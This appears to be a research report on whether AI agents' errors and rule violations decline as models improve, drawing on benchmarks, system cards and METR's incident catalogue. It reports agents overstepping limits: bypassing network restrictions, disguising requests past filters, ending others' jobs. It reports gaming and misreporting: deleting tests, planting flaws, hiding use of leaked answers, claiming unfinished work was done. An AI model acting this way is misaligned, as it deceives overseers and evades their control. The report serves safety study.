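There is good evidence that models have improved at simple tool calls. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, found that they have become substantially better at choosing the right tool for a single request. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) found that the leading models rarely invented tool names. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026), models chose the wrong tool or made a redundant call more often than they gave an argument of the wrong type. It concludes that the main difficulty has moved from the form of a call to its meaning.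 If so, some remaining failures are mistakes about what the user wants rather than slips.

Higher scores can exaggerate the progress, however. *ToolMATH* (2026) gave models mathematics problems and the tools needed to solve them. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, got 58 percent right, while GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 98 to 99 percent. But GPT-5 called a tool on only 4 percent of the problems and Gemini on 5 percent, so their scores mostly reflect how well they do mathematics without tools. Claude 4.6 is a better comparison, since it called tools on 66 percent of the problems and got 98 percent of those right, but it did about as well overall when the researchers replaced the right tools with irrelevant ones.

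*CLI-Universe* (2026) examined failed attempts at Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. A language model picked the main cause of each failure. Execution errors, such as repeating a step or not recognising when to stop, accounted for 16 percent of failures by a Claude Opus model, 23 percent by a GPT model, and 28 to 31 percent by GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They accounted for 44 percent of failures by a 32-billion-parameter model, which often got stuck repeating the same operation.

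These are shares of failures, so they don't show how often each model made the error. If the stronger models also failed less often overall, their rate of execution problems fell by more than the shares did. The category doesn't exactly match this report's definition, because it includes disobeying the specification, which could be a violation, and leaves out loss of context, which is a lapse.

Leading models can still misuse unfamiliar tools. In *AgentEscapeBench*, GPT-5 left out required arguments 8.7 times per task at one level of difficulty, and it was the only model that made more than a few formatting errors. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5, which dates from 2025, but it was far more capable than many models that rarely make such errors.

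The longest series of results is less encouraging. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks. Accuracy rose considerably, but reliability improved only slightly. Their overall reliability score combines how consistently an agent behaves when it repeats a task, how well it copes with disturbances such as a tool timing out, and how well its stated confidence predicts success.

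That score isn't a slip rate, and one of its components can hide a fall in errors. If *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the agent's consistency on that task is:

*consistency = (2p − 1)²*

An agent that succeeds in 10 percent of attempts gets the same consistency score, 0.64, as one that succeeds in 90 percent. An agent that always fails gets a perfect 1. The flat trend therefore shows that users still can't count on an agent to behave the same way twice, but it doesn't show that agents slip as often as before.

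### When no tool is connected

Anthropic has tested several generations of its models for one error, inventing a tool's output. The test consists of 500 requests to run code, read a file, use a shell or query a database, with no such tool connected. An honest model should reply that it lacks the tool. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview reports that earlier models often fabricated both a tool call and its result, while Mythos Preview consistently replied that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative, such as a command the user could run.

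*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page summarising the card, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 answered honestly 35 percent of the time, Opus 4.6 26 percent and Mythos Preview 85 percent. Opus 4.6 scored low largely because Anthropic selected requests on which that model tended to fabricate. Opus 4.5 may have had similar weaknesses, so the selection may have lowered its score too. The improvement is probably real but smaller than the difference in scores.

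Later models haven't improved steadily. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 gives results for four models on the same test and on 500 requests that mention something missing, such as an attachment the user never sent.

| Model | Honest answers, missing tool | Honest answers, missing material |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 85% | 94% |
| Opus 4.7 | 89% | 92% |
| Opus 4.8 | 95% | 91% |
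| Mythos 5 | 87% | 82% |

Mythos 5 was the most capable of the four but did worst when material was missing. Anthropic says this is because the model is more inclined to attempt an answer than to decline. That tendency helped it answer more factual questions correctly, but also led it to fabricate more when material was missing.

A fabricated result could be what Reason calls a strong habit intrusion, a type of slip, because output usually follows a request to run a command. But if the model internally represents that the command has not run, the fabrication is closer to deception.

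Similar errors turn up in real work. Anthropic ran an automated search for clear failures in 886 everyday sessions with a nearly final version of Mythos 5. In 16 sessions the model reported work as done or verified when it wasn't, in four it ignored an explicit instruction or required step, and in three it invented important details. These counts are probably too low, because the search was automated and looked only for obvious problems.

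### How much the surrounding software contributes

The missing-tool results reflect the models and their training, because no tools or scaffolding were involved. Many other gains come partly from the software around the model. For example, a program can prevent malformed tool calls by restricting the model's output so that every call has a valid format, even if the model is no more careful than before.

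Enforcing a format may also just shift errors elsewhere. Albayaydh and colleagues cite benchmark results on tasks that need several function calls. Models using a dedicated function-calling mode made the wrong number of calls about 77.5 times on average, compared with 21 for models that wrote their calls as ordinary text.

Software can also help an agent keep track of what it is doing. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) changed the tools but not the models. Some agents lost track of which folder they were in and ran commands in the wrong place, so one change made the tool report the new folder and its contents after each move. With GPT-4.1, these failures fell from three to one in 30 tasks. A stronger model seems to help as well, since this slip caused 23 percent of GPT-4.1's failures on file tasks but only 10 percent of those of o3, a model trained to reason before answering.

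The new tools raised success rates by an average of 7 percent across all the benchmarks, on tasks the researchers hadn't used to design the changes. By comparison, they put the gain from replacing o1 with its successor o3 at 2 to 3 percent on two of the same sets of tasks. Benchmark records that mix new models with new scaffolding therefore can't show how much the models improved. On WebArena, a test of web browsing, the success rate rose from about 14 percent to 61.7 percent in roughly eighteen months, but the higher figure came from an agent with specialised software.

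### Longer tasks can use up the gain

Even a large fall in the error rate may not give users more runs without errors, because people also give better agents longer tasks. If an agent has the same chance of an error at every step, then:

*chance of a clean run = (1 − error rate per step)^(number of steps)*

An agent with a 1 percent chance of error at each step has about a 37 percent chance of completing a 100-step task without error. If its error rate falls to a tenth of that, the chance rises to about 90 percent. But if people then give it 1,000-step tasks, the chance drops back to about 37 percent, and the agent again makes an average of one error per task.

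METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that leading agents complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Albayaydh and colleagues cite its finding that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR's later estimates show faster growth. If fatal errors are equally likely at any point in a task, each doubling halves their rate per hour of work. This is probably the best evidence that unrepaired failures are becoming rarer for a given amount of work. However, the measure doesn't separate execution errors from mistakes or inability, and agents still fail at half the tasks of the new length.

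The error rate may also rise during a long task, and the outcome would then be worse than the formula predicts. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study of web agents whose success rate fell from 40 or 50 percent to below 10 percent when researchers placed the same task in a longer history. The agents mostly lost track of the goal or got stuck in loops. In long software sessions, other agents reread files they had already processed and repeated calls that had failed.

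Errors can also cause more errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) placed wrong answers earlier in a model's context and found that its later answers became less accurate. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not. Their accuracy at the hundredth turn stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

### Errors that agents repair

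The calculation treats every error as spoiling the run, but agents notice and repair many of them. If an agent makes an error in 1 percent of its steps and repairs nine-tenths of those errors, only 0.1 percent of its steps leave a lasting error. A run of 100 steps would then have about a 90 percent chance of ending without a lasting error, compared with 37 percent if the agent repaired none. Better repair could therefore offset the effect of longer tasks even if agents slipped as often as before.

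In one small example, Mythos 5 used a command that stopped its own shell while it was running an evaluation, and it recovered in the next turn. Bi and colleagues say that powerful agents may correct early errors, so the first error in a record isn't always the one that caused the failure. In *The Tool Decathlon*, models that triggered more tool errors were not significantly less successful overall, possibly because they learned how the tools worked from the error messages. For most models, though, runs with such errors succeeded less often than runs without them.

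Agents are much worse at repairing errors that don't produce a clear message. *ReTerm* (2026) trained agents to recover from errors and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The training helped with all five types of error studied. But the agents recovered from at most 32 percent of errors of each type, except for incorrect use of commands, which the terminal usually reports. The other types included bad planning and inadequate checking, so the result suggests that slips are easier to repair than mistakes.

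Sometimes an agent turns an error into something that looks like a normal result. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied a personal assistant that ran continuously for months. A logging fault saved an error page in place of news, and the model wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" and sent it to the user. Three more of the 22 incidents Wu documented involved fabricated content. People reading the output eventually discovered about 70 percent of the failures, while the automatic tests mostly missed them. Wu included only failures that had gone unnoticed for a time, so these figures don't show how common such failures are.

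The error also has to be repairable. An agent can redo a mistyped search, but it can't recover a deleted folder that had no backup, however quickly it notices the mistake.

### Rules broken through distraction

Some execution errors look like violations in the published data. In Song and colleagues' study, agents working for an imaginary airline had rules about which bookings they could change, based on the time of purchase, the cabin and the customer's membership. The researchers attributed 21 percent of GPT-4.1's failures on these tasks to "domain rule violations", compared with 42 percent of GPT-4.1 mini's and 50 percent of o3's. These figures could make o3, the reasoning model, look the most willing to break rules.

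The models applied the same rules correctly when the researchers presented them in isolation, but made errors when the context also contained customer details, tool results and other instructions. The models had the rules but did not act on them, so these errors are best classed as lapses, not knowing breaches. The category also includes cases where an agent wrongly told a customer that a permitted change was forbidden. An agent that was breaking rules to finish its tasks would have no reason to make that error.

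Some of these breaches may have been mistakes instead, if the agent considered the rule but misjudged whether it applied. The percentages also don't show that o3 broke the rules more often, because they are shares of its failures and each model attempted only 30 airline tasks in this part of the study.

If a new model handles crowded contexts better, it will make fewer slips, and its recorded "violations" will fall even if it is just as willing as its predecessor to break a rule knowingly.

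### What would settle the trend

A study of agents like the one modelled on driver research could settle whether execution errors decline as models improve, if every model used the same scaffolding and the researchers recorded which errors the agent repaired and which were irreversible. Running every model with and without enforced formats would show how much of any improvement came from the software. When an agent broke a rule, the researchers could give it the same decision again with only the relevant facts, as Song and colleagues did.

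The number of actions matters more than the number of tasks for detecting a fall in the error rate. Suppose the rate fell from 0.1 to 0.05 percent per action. In 100,000 actions each, the older model would make about 100 errors and the newer one about 50. If errors were independent, chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. Each model would take 100,000 actions in 100 runs of 1,000 steps, but researchers would need more runs because errors tend to cluster within runs.

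They would also need to know how many actions agents take in ordinary use and how quickly that number is growing. If unrepaired errors per action halve while the average task comes to take three times as many actions, the average task will contain 50 percent more unrepaired errors.

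## Whether agents know they are breaking a rule, and why they do it

The airline agents in Song and colleagues' study broke rules that they had lost track of. Other agents have broken a rule after writing down that it might apply. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had bypassed a restriction on its network access after writing in its reasoning that this "could be considered evading the environment's security controls". The model considered the restriction and went ahead, so the act counts as a violation.

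Few cases include such a plain statement, so Anthropic's researchers have looked inside the models for signs of knowledge that the written reasoning leaves out.

### How to look for knowledge inside a model

To interpret Mythos Preview's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text, Anthropic relied mainly on three tools.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate neural network that learns to rebuild each list of numbers from a small selection of patterns, called features:

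*activations ≈ strength 1 × pattern 1 + strength 2 × pattern 2 + …*

Most features have zero strength on any one piece of text. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts on which it is strongest. If those texts are mostly about hiding evidence, they might label the feature "concealment". If the feature then becomes active while an agent edits a log, they take this as a sign that the model associates the edit with concealment.

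An activation verbalizer is a version of the model that Anthropic trained to describe activations in ordinary language. Its descriptions are easy to read but can include made-up details, so Anthropic gives more weight to ideas that recur at several points in the text.

In a steering test, researchers strengthen or weaken a pattern while the model is working and see whether its behaviour changes. This can show what influences an act, which the autoencoder and the verbalizer can't do because they show only what accompanies it.

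Anthropic also used features to screen training transcripts, flagging those in which a feature of interest was about as active as in the top 1 percent of a comparison set. A Claude-based system then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting groups, such as those where the model was only reading about the subject. Researchers reviewed the most worrying ones.

Without those later steps, a flag is weak evidence of a knowing violation, because such violations are rare. Suppose one of 10,000 transcripts contains a knowing violation and gets flagged, along with 1 percent of the others. About 100 of the 101 flags would be false alarms.

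### What the readings found

Anthropic concluded in its April 2026 system card that Mythos Preview "often recognizes transgressive actions as such while taking them". Internal features for rule violation, security risk and concealment were regularly active during unwanted acts, even when the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of these concepts.

In the most convincing episode, Anthropic had told an early version not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, so this part was probably an accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. The model submitted the leaked figure without saying where it came from and widened its stated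 margin of error to avoid suspicion, writing that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

In this episode, an execution error led to a violation, and the internal readings changed where we would expect. The written reasoning agrees with the readings, so the episode is a useful check on them.

The June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a case where the model's stated purpose conflicted with evidence from its activations. Mythos 5 was told not to access the internet directly. It said it would next check whether the network worked, but it disguised the request to get past a filter. Text decoded from its activations described this as a deliberate bypass.

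In the summary of that card, Anthropic writes without qualification that the model is aware its reckless or destructive actions are transgressive. In the detailed findings, it claims this only for "some cases". The evidence supports only the narrower claim, because Anthropic ran its decoding tools on transcripts it had already identified as concerning. Such a sample can show that agents sometimes know they are breaking a rule, but not how often.

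### What the readings cannot show

A model can represent an act as dangerous without representing it as forbidden. When Mythos Preview searched a program's memory for credentials, features for security risk were active, but Anthropic found no clear evidence that the model knew the search was wrong. An agent repairing a security flaw with full permission would presumably activate some of the same features, so researchers would need to know how active those features are during similar permitted work.

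A model can also know that it is getting around a check and still regard this as legitimate. In one session, a safety filter stopped an early version of Mythos Preview from adding a dangerous permission to a script. The model agreed that the filter was right, then tried to get the same result indirectly. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, but the verbalizer described the model as treating its new approach as acceptable. After a second block, it wrote the script without the permission. The indirect attempt still meets the working definition of a violation, which requires the agent to take account of a rule but doesn't require it to feel guilty about breaking it.

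A feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing can also become active when the model has broken no rule. In one training task, the model had to delete some files, but because of a bug it had no tool for deleting them. It got rid of their contents another way, and the feature became active even though the solution was valid and nobody had forbidden it. Investigators therefore can't infer from this activation that a rule existed, and have to check the instructions.

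When researchers steered the model in the credentials episode by weakening a feature for unsafe and risky code, it pursued its task by ordinary means. Surprisingly, strengthening the feature also made the search for credentials less common, because the model more often called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate boost increased the unwanted behavior and only a stronger one reduced it.

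Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the act and a negative association with it. An active feature might therefore make the act more or less likely, and we can't tell which from how strongly it activates alone.

Anthropic cautions that the decoded descriptions can be hallucinations, and that on their own they indicate only that the model associates its situation with a concept.

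Some evidence that models know they are breaking a rule doesn't depend on activations. In Anthropic's tests on its own infrastructure, every Claude model tested sometimes concealed that it had seen data it was not supposed to use. The models were less likely to admit using the data when Anthropic described this as "cheating". They seem to have treated it as something to hide, although they may also have inferred from the word how seriously the user would take an admission. Mythos 5 was much more likely than earlier models to volunteer that it had seen leaked information.

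### METR's 44 incidents

Anthropic's findings come from its own staff and models. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers more developers. It lists 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and METR scores each for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond what it was supposed to do) and deception (the steps it took to avoid detection or hide its actions).

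Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case.

| Source | Incidents | How METR selected them |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests | 18 | The most interesting cases in a quick review of cheating attempts |
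| Anthropic system cards | 21 | Public incidents described in enough detail |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | Public incidents described in enough detail |
| Companies in METR's assessment | 2 | Incidents that the companies shared anonymously |

METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It graded both overreach and deception in four tiers, by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within the bounds of the task, and the highest covers those that resisted an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. Claude Opus 4.7 then placed each incident within its tier, scoring overreach by how hard the same action would have been for a person and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably. Seven of the incidents come from that model's own system card, so it was partly rating its own behaviour.

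Nobody can calculate a rate from this catalogue, because that requires knowing how many runs could have produced a similar incident. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests but included only 18 incidents from them. It relied on companies for most of the other incidents, and warns that they may have missed or withheld much more severe ones.

For the same reason, 25 out of 44 is not the probability that a violation involves deception. Deceptive incidents are more interesting, so companies are more likely to describe them in detail and METR is more likely to pick them. Anthropic's large share, 21 incidents, may similarly reflect how much the company publishes. Those incidents also can't independently confirm Anthropic's findings, because they came from Anthropic.

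METR included only incidents that it judged deliberate, so its catalogue is good evidence that knowing violations happen, but it can't be used to estimate what share of all rule violations they make up. Knowing violations occur with more than one developer's models. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found agents built on models from both OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions online.

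### Why people break rules

Even when an agent clearly knew about a rule, we need to know why it broke the rule. Safety researchers have classified human violations by why people commit them, and James Reason describes the main types in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*.

A routine violation is a habit of cutting corners, such as walking across the grass in a park because the official path takes longer. Clumsy procedures encourage such habits, as do workplaces that rarely punish violations or reward compliance.

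A situational violation happens because the job can't be done within the rules. British Rail forbade its shunters, who coupled wagons together, to stand between moving wagons. But some couplings were too short to connect except at the moment the wagons met and the buffers compressed. Shunters stood between the wagons to connect them, and some died each year.

Situational violations can turn into routine ones. Reason points out that people may first break a rule because they have to, then find that the forbidden way is easier and keep using it.

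Writers differ most on optimising violations. Reason says they serve goals unrelated to the task, such as a driver's enjoyment of speed. Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues (2016), in *Bending The Rules*, include relieving boredom and trying to impress, but also staff looking for ways to improve production. *Human error*, from SHP, a magazine for safety professionals, gives the example of improvising to work more efficiently. This last meaning suits AI agents best, if efficiency includes scoring higher as well as working faster.

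Other lists leave this type out. *Understanding human failure* lists only routine, situational and exceptional violations, as does *Human factors* from NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore safety regulator. Exceptional violations happen in rare circumstances, such as when a worker climbs into a gas-filled pit to save a colleague. HPOG's *Human error and non compliance* lists six types, including breaking a rule for the employer's benefit.

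HPOG and Hudson and colleagues also include "unintentional" violations, in which someone has misunderstood the rule. Hudson and colleagues concede that, strictly speaking, a violation has to be deliberate. For AI agents, these cases are better called mistakes, because otherwise "violation" would no longer show whether the agent knew it was breaking a rule.

Hudson and colleagues also tested what predicts rule-breaking, in a survey of 182 operators and supervisors on North Sea platforms. Four factors accounted for 64 percent of the variation in violations:

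- an expectation that the job will require bending the rules;
- a feeling of being skilled enough to work without the procedures, which they call "powerfulness";
- an eye for opportunities to do the job faster or better;
- poor planning, which leaves people solving problems as they arise.

Good intentions did not predict compliance well. If AI agents resembled these workers, more capable ones might break more rules, since they can do more without following the procedure and will find more opportunities to skip it. But the survey compared people with one another, and it measured feelings and expectations that have no established counterpart in a language model.

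### Sorting the agents' cases

The table sorts some of the incidents from the training and internal use of Mythos Preview by type. The types are a best guess based on Anthropic's descriptions, and most of the incidents involved early versions of the model.

| What the agent did | Likely type | Evidence that it knew |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted failing tests instead of repairing the fault | Routine, if training made it a habit | None in the description |
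| Tried to manipulate an AI judge that kept rejecting its work | Optimising | Its reasoning correctly named the manipulation |
| Planted security flaws in code and reported them as discoveries | Optimising | It presented them as already there |
| Worked around missing access or a broken tool | Situational | Varies; some attempts followed an explicit warning |
| Tried to post a comment when it had permission only to read | Situational | It labelled the attempt a trial run, which was false |
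| Edited files without permission and hid the change | Situational | It called its method "sneaky", and concealment features were active |

Fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's monitored outputs were attempts to get around restrictions. Anthropic says the ones it detected were never subtle and often failed. Most happened when missing access or a fault blocked the task.

This fits the situational type well, but partly because of what Anthropic was counting, since an agent can only get around a restriction that is in its way. The missing access was usually something the task needed, which is more informative because an agent that wanted power for its own sake would also collect access it had no use for. However, Anthropic reports in its June card that Mythos 5 sometimes probed the limits of test environments in ways not strictly relevant to its task.

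Giving an agent the right access would prevent many situational violations without making the agent any less willing to commit them. Hudson and colleagues found a similar pattern among offshore workers. In one survey, 34 percent of respondents were what they called "wolves in sheep's clothing", workers who had not broken rules recently but would have had no great difficulty doing so.

Cases that involve a score can be hard to distinguish from situational ones. In one case, an AI judge had rejected the model's work several times, partly for good reasons and partly because of a fault in the surrounding software. The model may have been trying to improve its score, to get past a broken check, or both.

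Deleting tests is even harder to classify. Anthropic says it had seen the same behaviour in earlier models, which suggests a habit. It also traced some unwanted acts to training data that had rewarded closely related behaviour. But the deletion would be an optimising violation if the agent did it to raise its score, or a situational one if the agent did it because the test contradicted its instructions and no legitimate fix could pass. If the agent wrongly believed the test was obsolete, and nobody had told it to leave the tests alone, the deletion was a mistake.

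Some shortcuts break no rule. Mythos 5 once found a finished reference solution among the files for a coding task and used it. Nothing in the task forbade this, but the model did not mention using the solution in its final report. Descriptions decoded from its activations suggested that it was trying to make its choice look like good engineering.

### Where the human types fit badly

Routine violations spread through a human workplace because colleagues commit them and nobody objects. An agent often begins a task with no memory of earlier ones, so it can't learn from a shortcut that went unpunished last week. Its habits come largely from training, and every copy of the model has them from the start.

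Optimising violations, which people commit to gain something, also have a different meaning for agents. A worker who skips a check can go home earlier, but an agent in ordinary use normally receives no reward for finishing quickly or scoring well. When we say that an agent broke a rule "to gain" something, we probably mean that similar acts raised its score during training. Its optimising violations therefore look a lot like routine ones, since both may be habits that training rewarded.

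Situational violations carry over best to AI agents, though it can be unclear whether an agent has committed one. If a bug stops an agent from running any commands, getting around the bug may break no rule, because nobody has decided that the agent shouldn't run them. The same act would be a violation if someone had restricted the commands on purpose, and the agent may be unable to tell which is the case.

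An agent is also usually allowed to stop and tell the user what is missing. The shunters could have refused to couple the wagons too, but they would have held up a train and might have annoyed their employer. An agent that stops faces no comparable consequences. If it carries on anyway, one likely reason is that its training scored an honest report of failure as a failure.

### The case for carelessness

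The models in many of these incidents may have known less than the descriptions suggest. Anthropic often calls the acts "reckless", and says it uses the word loosely for cases where a model appears to ignore a stated or commonsense safety limit, generally without implying anything about the model's reasoning. The word has a stricter meaning in safety management. *Managing human reliability*, guidance from Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum, defines a reckless violation as breaking rules despite known dangers to oneself and others. A reader who assumed this meaning would credit the model with knowledge that Anthropic has not claimed.

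Instructions can also be ambiguous. In the credentials episode, the user had asked Mythos Preview to publish a signed code change. The model correctly reported that it lacked the credentials, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model started looking for credentials only after this reply. The reply implied that the model already had the access it needed, though it didn't authorise a search of another program's memory.

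Some agents may believe they have permission when they don't. Early users of Mythos 5 reported rare cases in which it hallucinated that a user had requested or approved a risky act. An agent with such a false belief has made a mistake, unless it adopted the belief for convenience. In one case, Mythos 5 had been asked to publish one document and argued that the request also covered overwriting another, though "less explicitly". It reached that view after a filter had blocked the change for lack of authorisation, which makes an innocent misreading harder to believe.

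An agent can also break a rule knowingly and in good faith. Mythos 5 once lacked permission to edit the files its task required. It considered whether a human reviewer would find a workaround alarming, and decided that a reasonable operator would prefer a disclosed workaround to failure. It then used one and described what it had done in its final message. This resembles the well-intentioned violations that NOPSEMA regards as typical of people at work.

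The strongest example for the view that agents are careless is an early version of Mythos Preview that shut down every user's evaluation jobs, despite warnings, when a researcher wanted to end only one. Anthropic's summary quotes none of the model's reasoning, and a warning doesn't prove that the model foresaw what its command would do. The command may have matched more jobs than the model intended, which would be a slip. The model may also have wrongly believed that all the jobs belonged to the researcher, which would be a mistake. If it knew that other people's jobs would stop and went ahead, that would be a violation.

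Experiments on destructive acts give some support to the view that agents break rules through carelessness. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened patterns for calm, positive emotions in an earlier version of Mythos Preview, the model deliberated less and did more damage. Strengthening patterns for frustration, or for a cautious and analytical character, had the opposite effect. If stopping to think often prevents destructive acts, many of them probably happen because the model didn't fully consider the consequences.

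Carelessness can't explain the cover-ups, though, because an agent that adjusts its answer to avoid suspicion must have some grasp of what it has to hide. Anthropic found clear cases of this in fewer than one in a million of the coding transcripts it monitored, and none in the final version of Mythos Preview. Agents do knowingly break rules, but for most of the other overeager acts the published evidence doesn't show whether the agent knew it was breaking a rule or was careless.

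### A test that would separate the two readings

Researchers could settle a case like the evaluation jobs by rerunning it many times in a realistic simulation. They would vary whether the model sees a plain list of the jobs its command would end, with their owners, and whether the permitted method, ending only the requested job, is quick or slow.

The next table gives invented results for two imaginary agents. Each percentage is the share of runs in which the agent ends other people's jobs.

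| Situation | Careless agent | Knowing agent |
|---|---|---|
| No list, permitted method quick | 40% | 5% |
| No list, permitted method slow | 40% | 40% |
| List shown, permitted method quick | 2% | 5% |
| List shown, permitted method slow | 2% | 40% |

An agent that breaks the rule through carelessness nearly always stops once it sees a list of whose jobs its command would put at risk, even if the permitted method is slow. An agent that breaks it knowingly already understood what the command would do, so the list makes no difference. It changes its behaviour only when following the rule becomes easier.

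The list might also remind the model of the warning, so a comparison group should see an equally prominent list of irrelevant facts with the same reminder attached. Another version could show the list only if the model asks for it. A model that checks the list when the permitted method is quick, but not when it is slow, may be avoiding information that would require it to do more work.

Internal readings would be more convincing in such an experiment than in incidents chosen afterwards. Researchers could name the relevant features in advance, then compare the features' activity in runs that break the rule and in runs that do equally risky but permitted work. Steering those features could then show whether they affect the decision.

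Researchers could rerun the agent to find out whether it knew it was breaking a rule, but they would learn less about where its willingness came from. To trace that, they would need to search the training data for similar acts and check whether those acts were rewarded. Outsiders rarely have access to that data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

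## Whether violations become more or less common as models improve

Investigating a single incident can show that an agent knowingly broke a rule, but finding out whether newer agents do so more often than older ones requires rates from several generations of models. Anthropic's published results for its Claude models mostly show bad behaviour declining, while some tests by outside organisations show more capable models behaving worse. Both findings can be right, because "more common" can mean several things.

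Most of the tests count acts that look bad from outside, such as deleting files without permission, and don't establish whether the agent considered a rule. Some of these acts are probably slips or mistakes, so a falling count doesn't always mean fewer violations.

### Three ways to count

Someone who says that violations are rising or falling may mean any of these quantities:

- violations per run, the share of all runs in which the agent commits a violation;
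- violations per usable opportunity, where a usable opportunity is a run in which a rule stands in the agent's way and the agent has the skill to get around it;
- the share of all failures that are violations.

Violations per run depend partly on how often the agent meets an opportunity it can use:

*violations per run = share of runs with a rule in the way × share of those where the agent could get around it × share of those where it does*

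The table compares two invented agents over 1,000 runs each.

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a rule in the way | 100 | 100 |
| Runs where the agent could get around the rule | 10 | 80 |
| Violations | 5 | 8 |
| Failures of all kinds | 200 | 20 |
| Violations per run | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Violations per usable opportunity | 50% | 10% |
| Share of failures that are violations | 2.5% | 40% |

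The newer agent is far less likely to break a rule it can get around, but it commits more violations because it can get around many more rules. Its failures are also much more likely to be deliberate.

The harm formula should use violations per run, while violations per usable opportunity come closest to measuring willingness. The share of failures that are violations helps an investigator decide what to suspect, but it can rise even as violations become rarer. If the newer agent committed only two violations and its other 12 failures stayed the same, violations would still make up 14 percent of its failures, compared with 2.5 percent for the older agent.

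Published violation rates often leave out how many opportunities the model had. For example, Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05 percent of its training episodes. Anthropic says these attempts were rare even in episodes where they could have worked and helped, but doesn't say how many such episodes there were. If they made up 1 percent of the total, the model tried in about 5 percent of them.

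A model can also have no recorded violations because it had no opportunity to commit one. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on an outside partner's test of Claude Fable 5.1 (Claude Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards). The model worked in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, but could send code to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, it used the compiler to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then found that Fable 5 had done the same. The partner closed this route before Claude Opus 5 was tested, so nobody knows whether Opus 5 would have used it.

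### A tempting job on a simulated system

Anthropic built a test for Mythos Preview in which every run could tempt the agent to do something destructive that nobody authorised. The agent takes over a half-finished job that is hard to complete without side effects, with little time and nobody available to give guidance. Another language model makes up the output of each command, so nothing real is at risk.

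An agent could avoid destroying anything by doing nothing, so the test also marks an agent as "ineffective" if it gives up at the first difficulty or refuses before establishing that the job can't be done safely.

Mythos Preview was destructive in 0.3 percent of cases and ineffective in a further 0.5 percent. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a web page summarising this part of the system card, gives its failure rate as 0.8 percent, compared with 25.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.2 percent for Opus 4.6. These failure rates include both destructive and ineffective runs, although the page lists them under "Destructive production eval".

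The totals still put an upper limit on how much destructive behaviour fell. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview had the lowest score on both measures, so Opus 4.6 must have been ineffective in more than 0.5 percent of cases and therefore destructive in less than 7.7 percent. The rate of destructive acts fell by a factor of 26 at most between the two models, and possibly by much less.

This is fairly good evidence about willingness to commit violations. Deleting something or disrupting a service takes little skill, so the older models could presumably have done it as easily as Mythos Preview at nearly every opportunity they had.

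The result also shows how the share of failures can mislead. Destructive acts made up three-eighths of Mythos Preview's failures on this test, but their rate was only three in 1,000.

### Replaying real sessions

Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 by replaying real coding sessions from the point just before one of them did something destructive without explicit permission. A language model judged whether each model's next action was destructive.

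*Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18 to 25 percent of these replays, compared with 0.3 percent of cases on the simulated job. Opus 4.6 acted destructively in 40 to 48 percent of the replays. The replays start at moments when an agent had already gone wrong once, so they don't measure how often such moments arise in ordinary work.

The choice of sessions also affects the comparison. Suppose two models are equally careful overall but go wrong in different situations. If researchers replay only the sessions in which one of them went wrong, that model will look worse. To allow for this, Anthropic used sessions from both models. The size of the difference depended heavily on which model's sessions it used, but Mythos Preview did better on both sets, including the one drawn from sessions in which its own versions had gone wrong.

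Even that result may partly reflect targeted training. The Mythos Preview sessions came from several versions of the model, and Anthropic had adjusted the training after seeing such behaviour. The final model may have improved most in the kinds of situation that earlier versions handled badly.

### Tasks that nobody can complete honestly

On impossible tasks, where every model would have to cheat to pass, Mythos Preview did better than earlier Claude models. In May 2026, Anthropic repeated the graphical desktop version of this test for Claude Opus 4.8, using sets of instructions that encouraged or discouraged improvising. Opus 4.8 improvised less than all earlier Claude models under every set.

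Opus 4.8 was a less capable model than Mythos Preview, so greater capability can't explain why it did better. A difference in training is the more likely reason.

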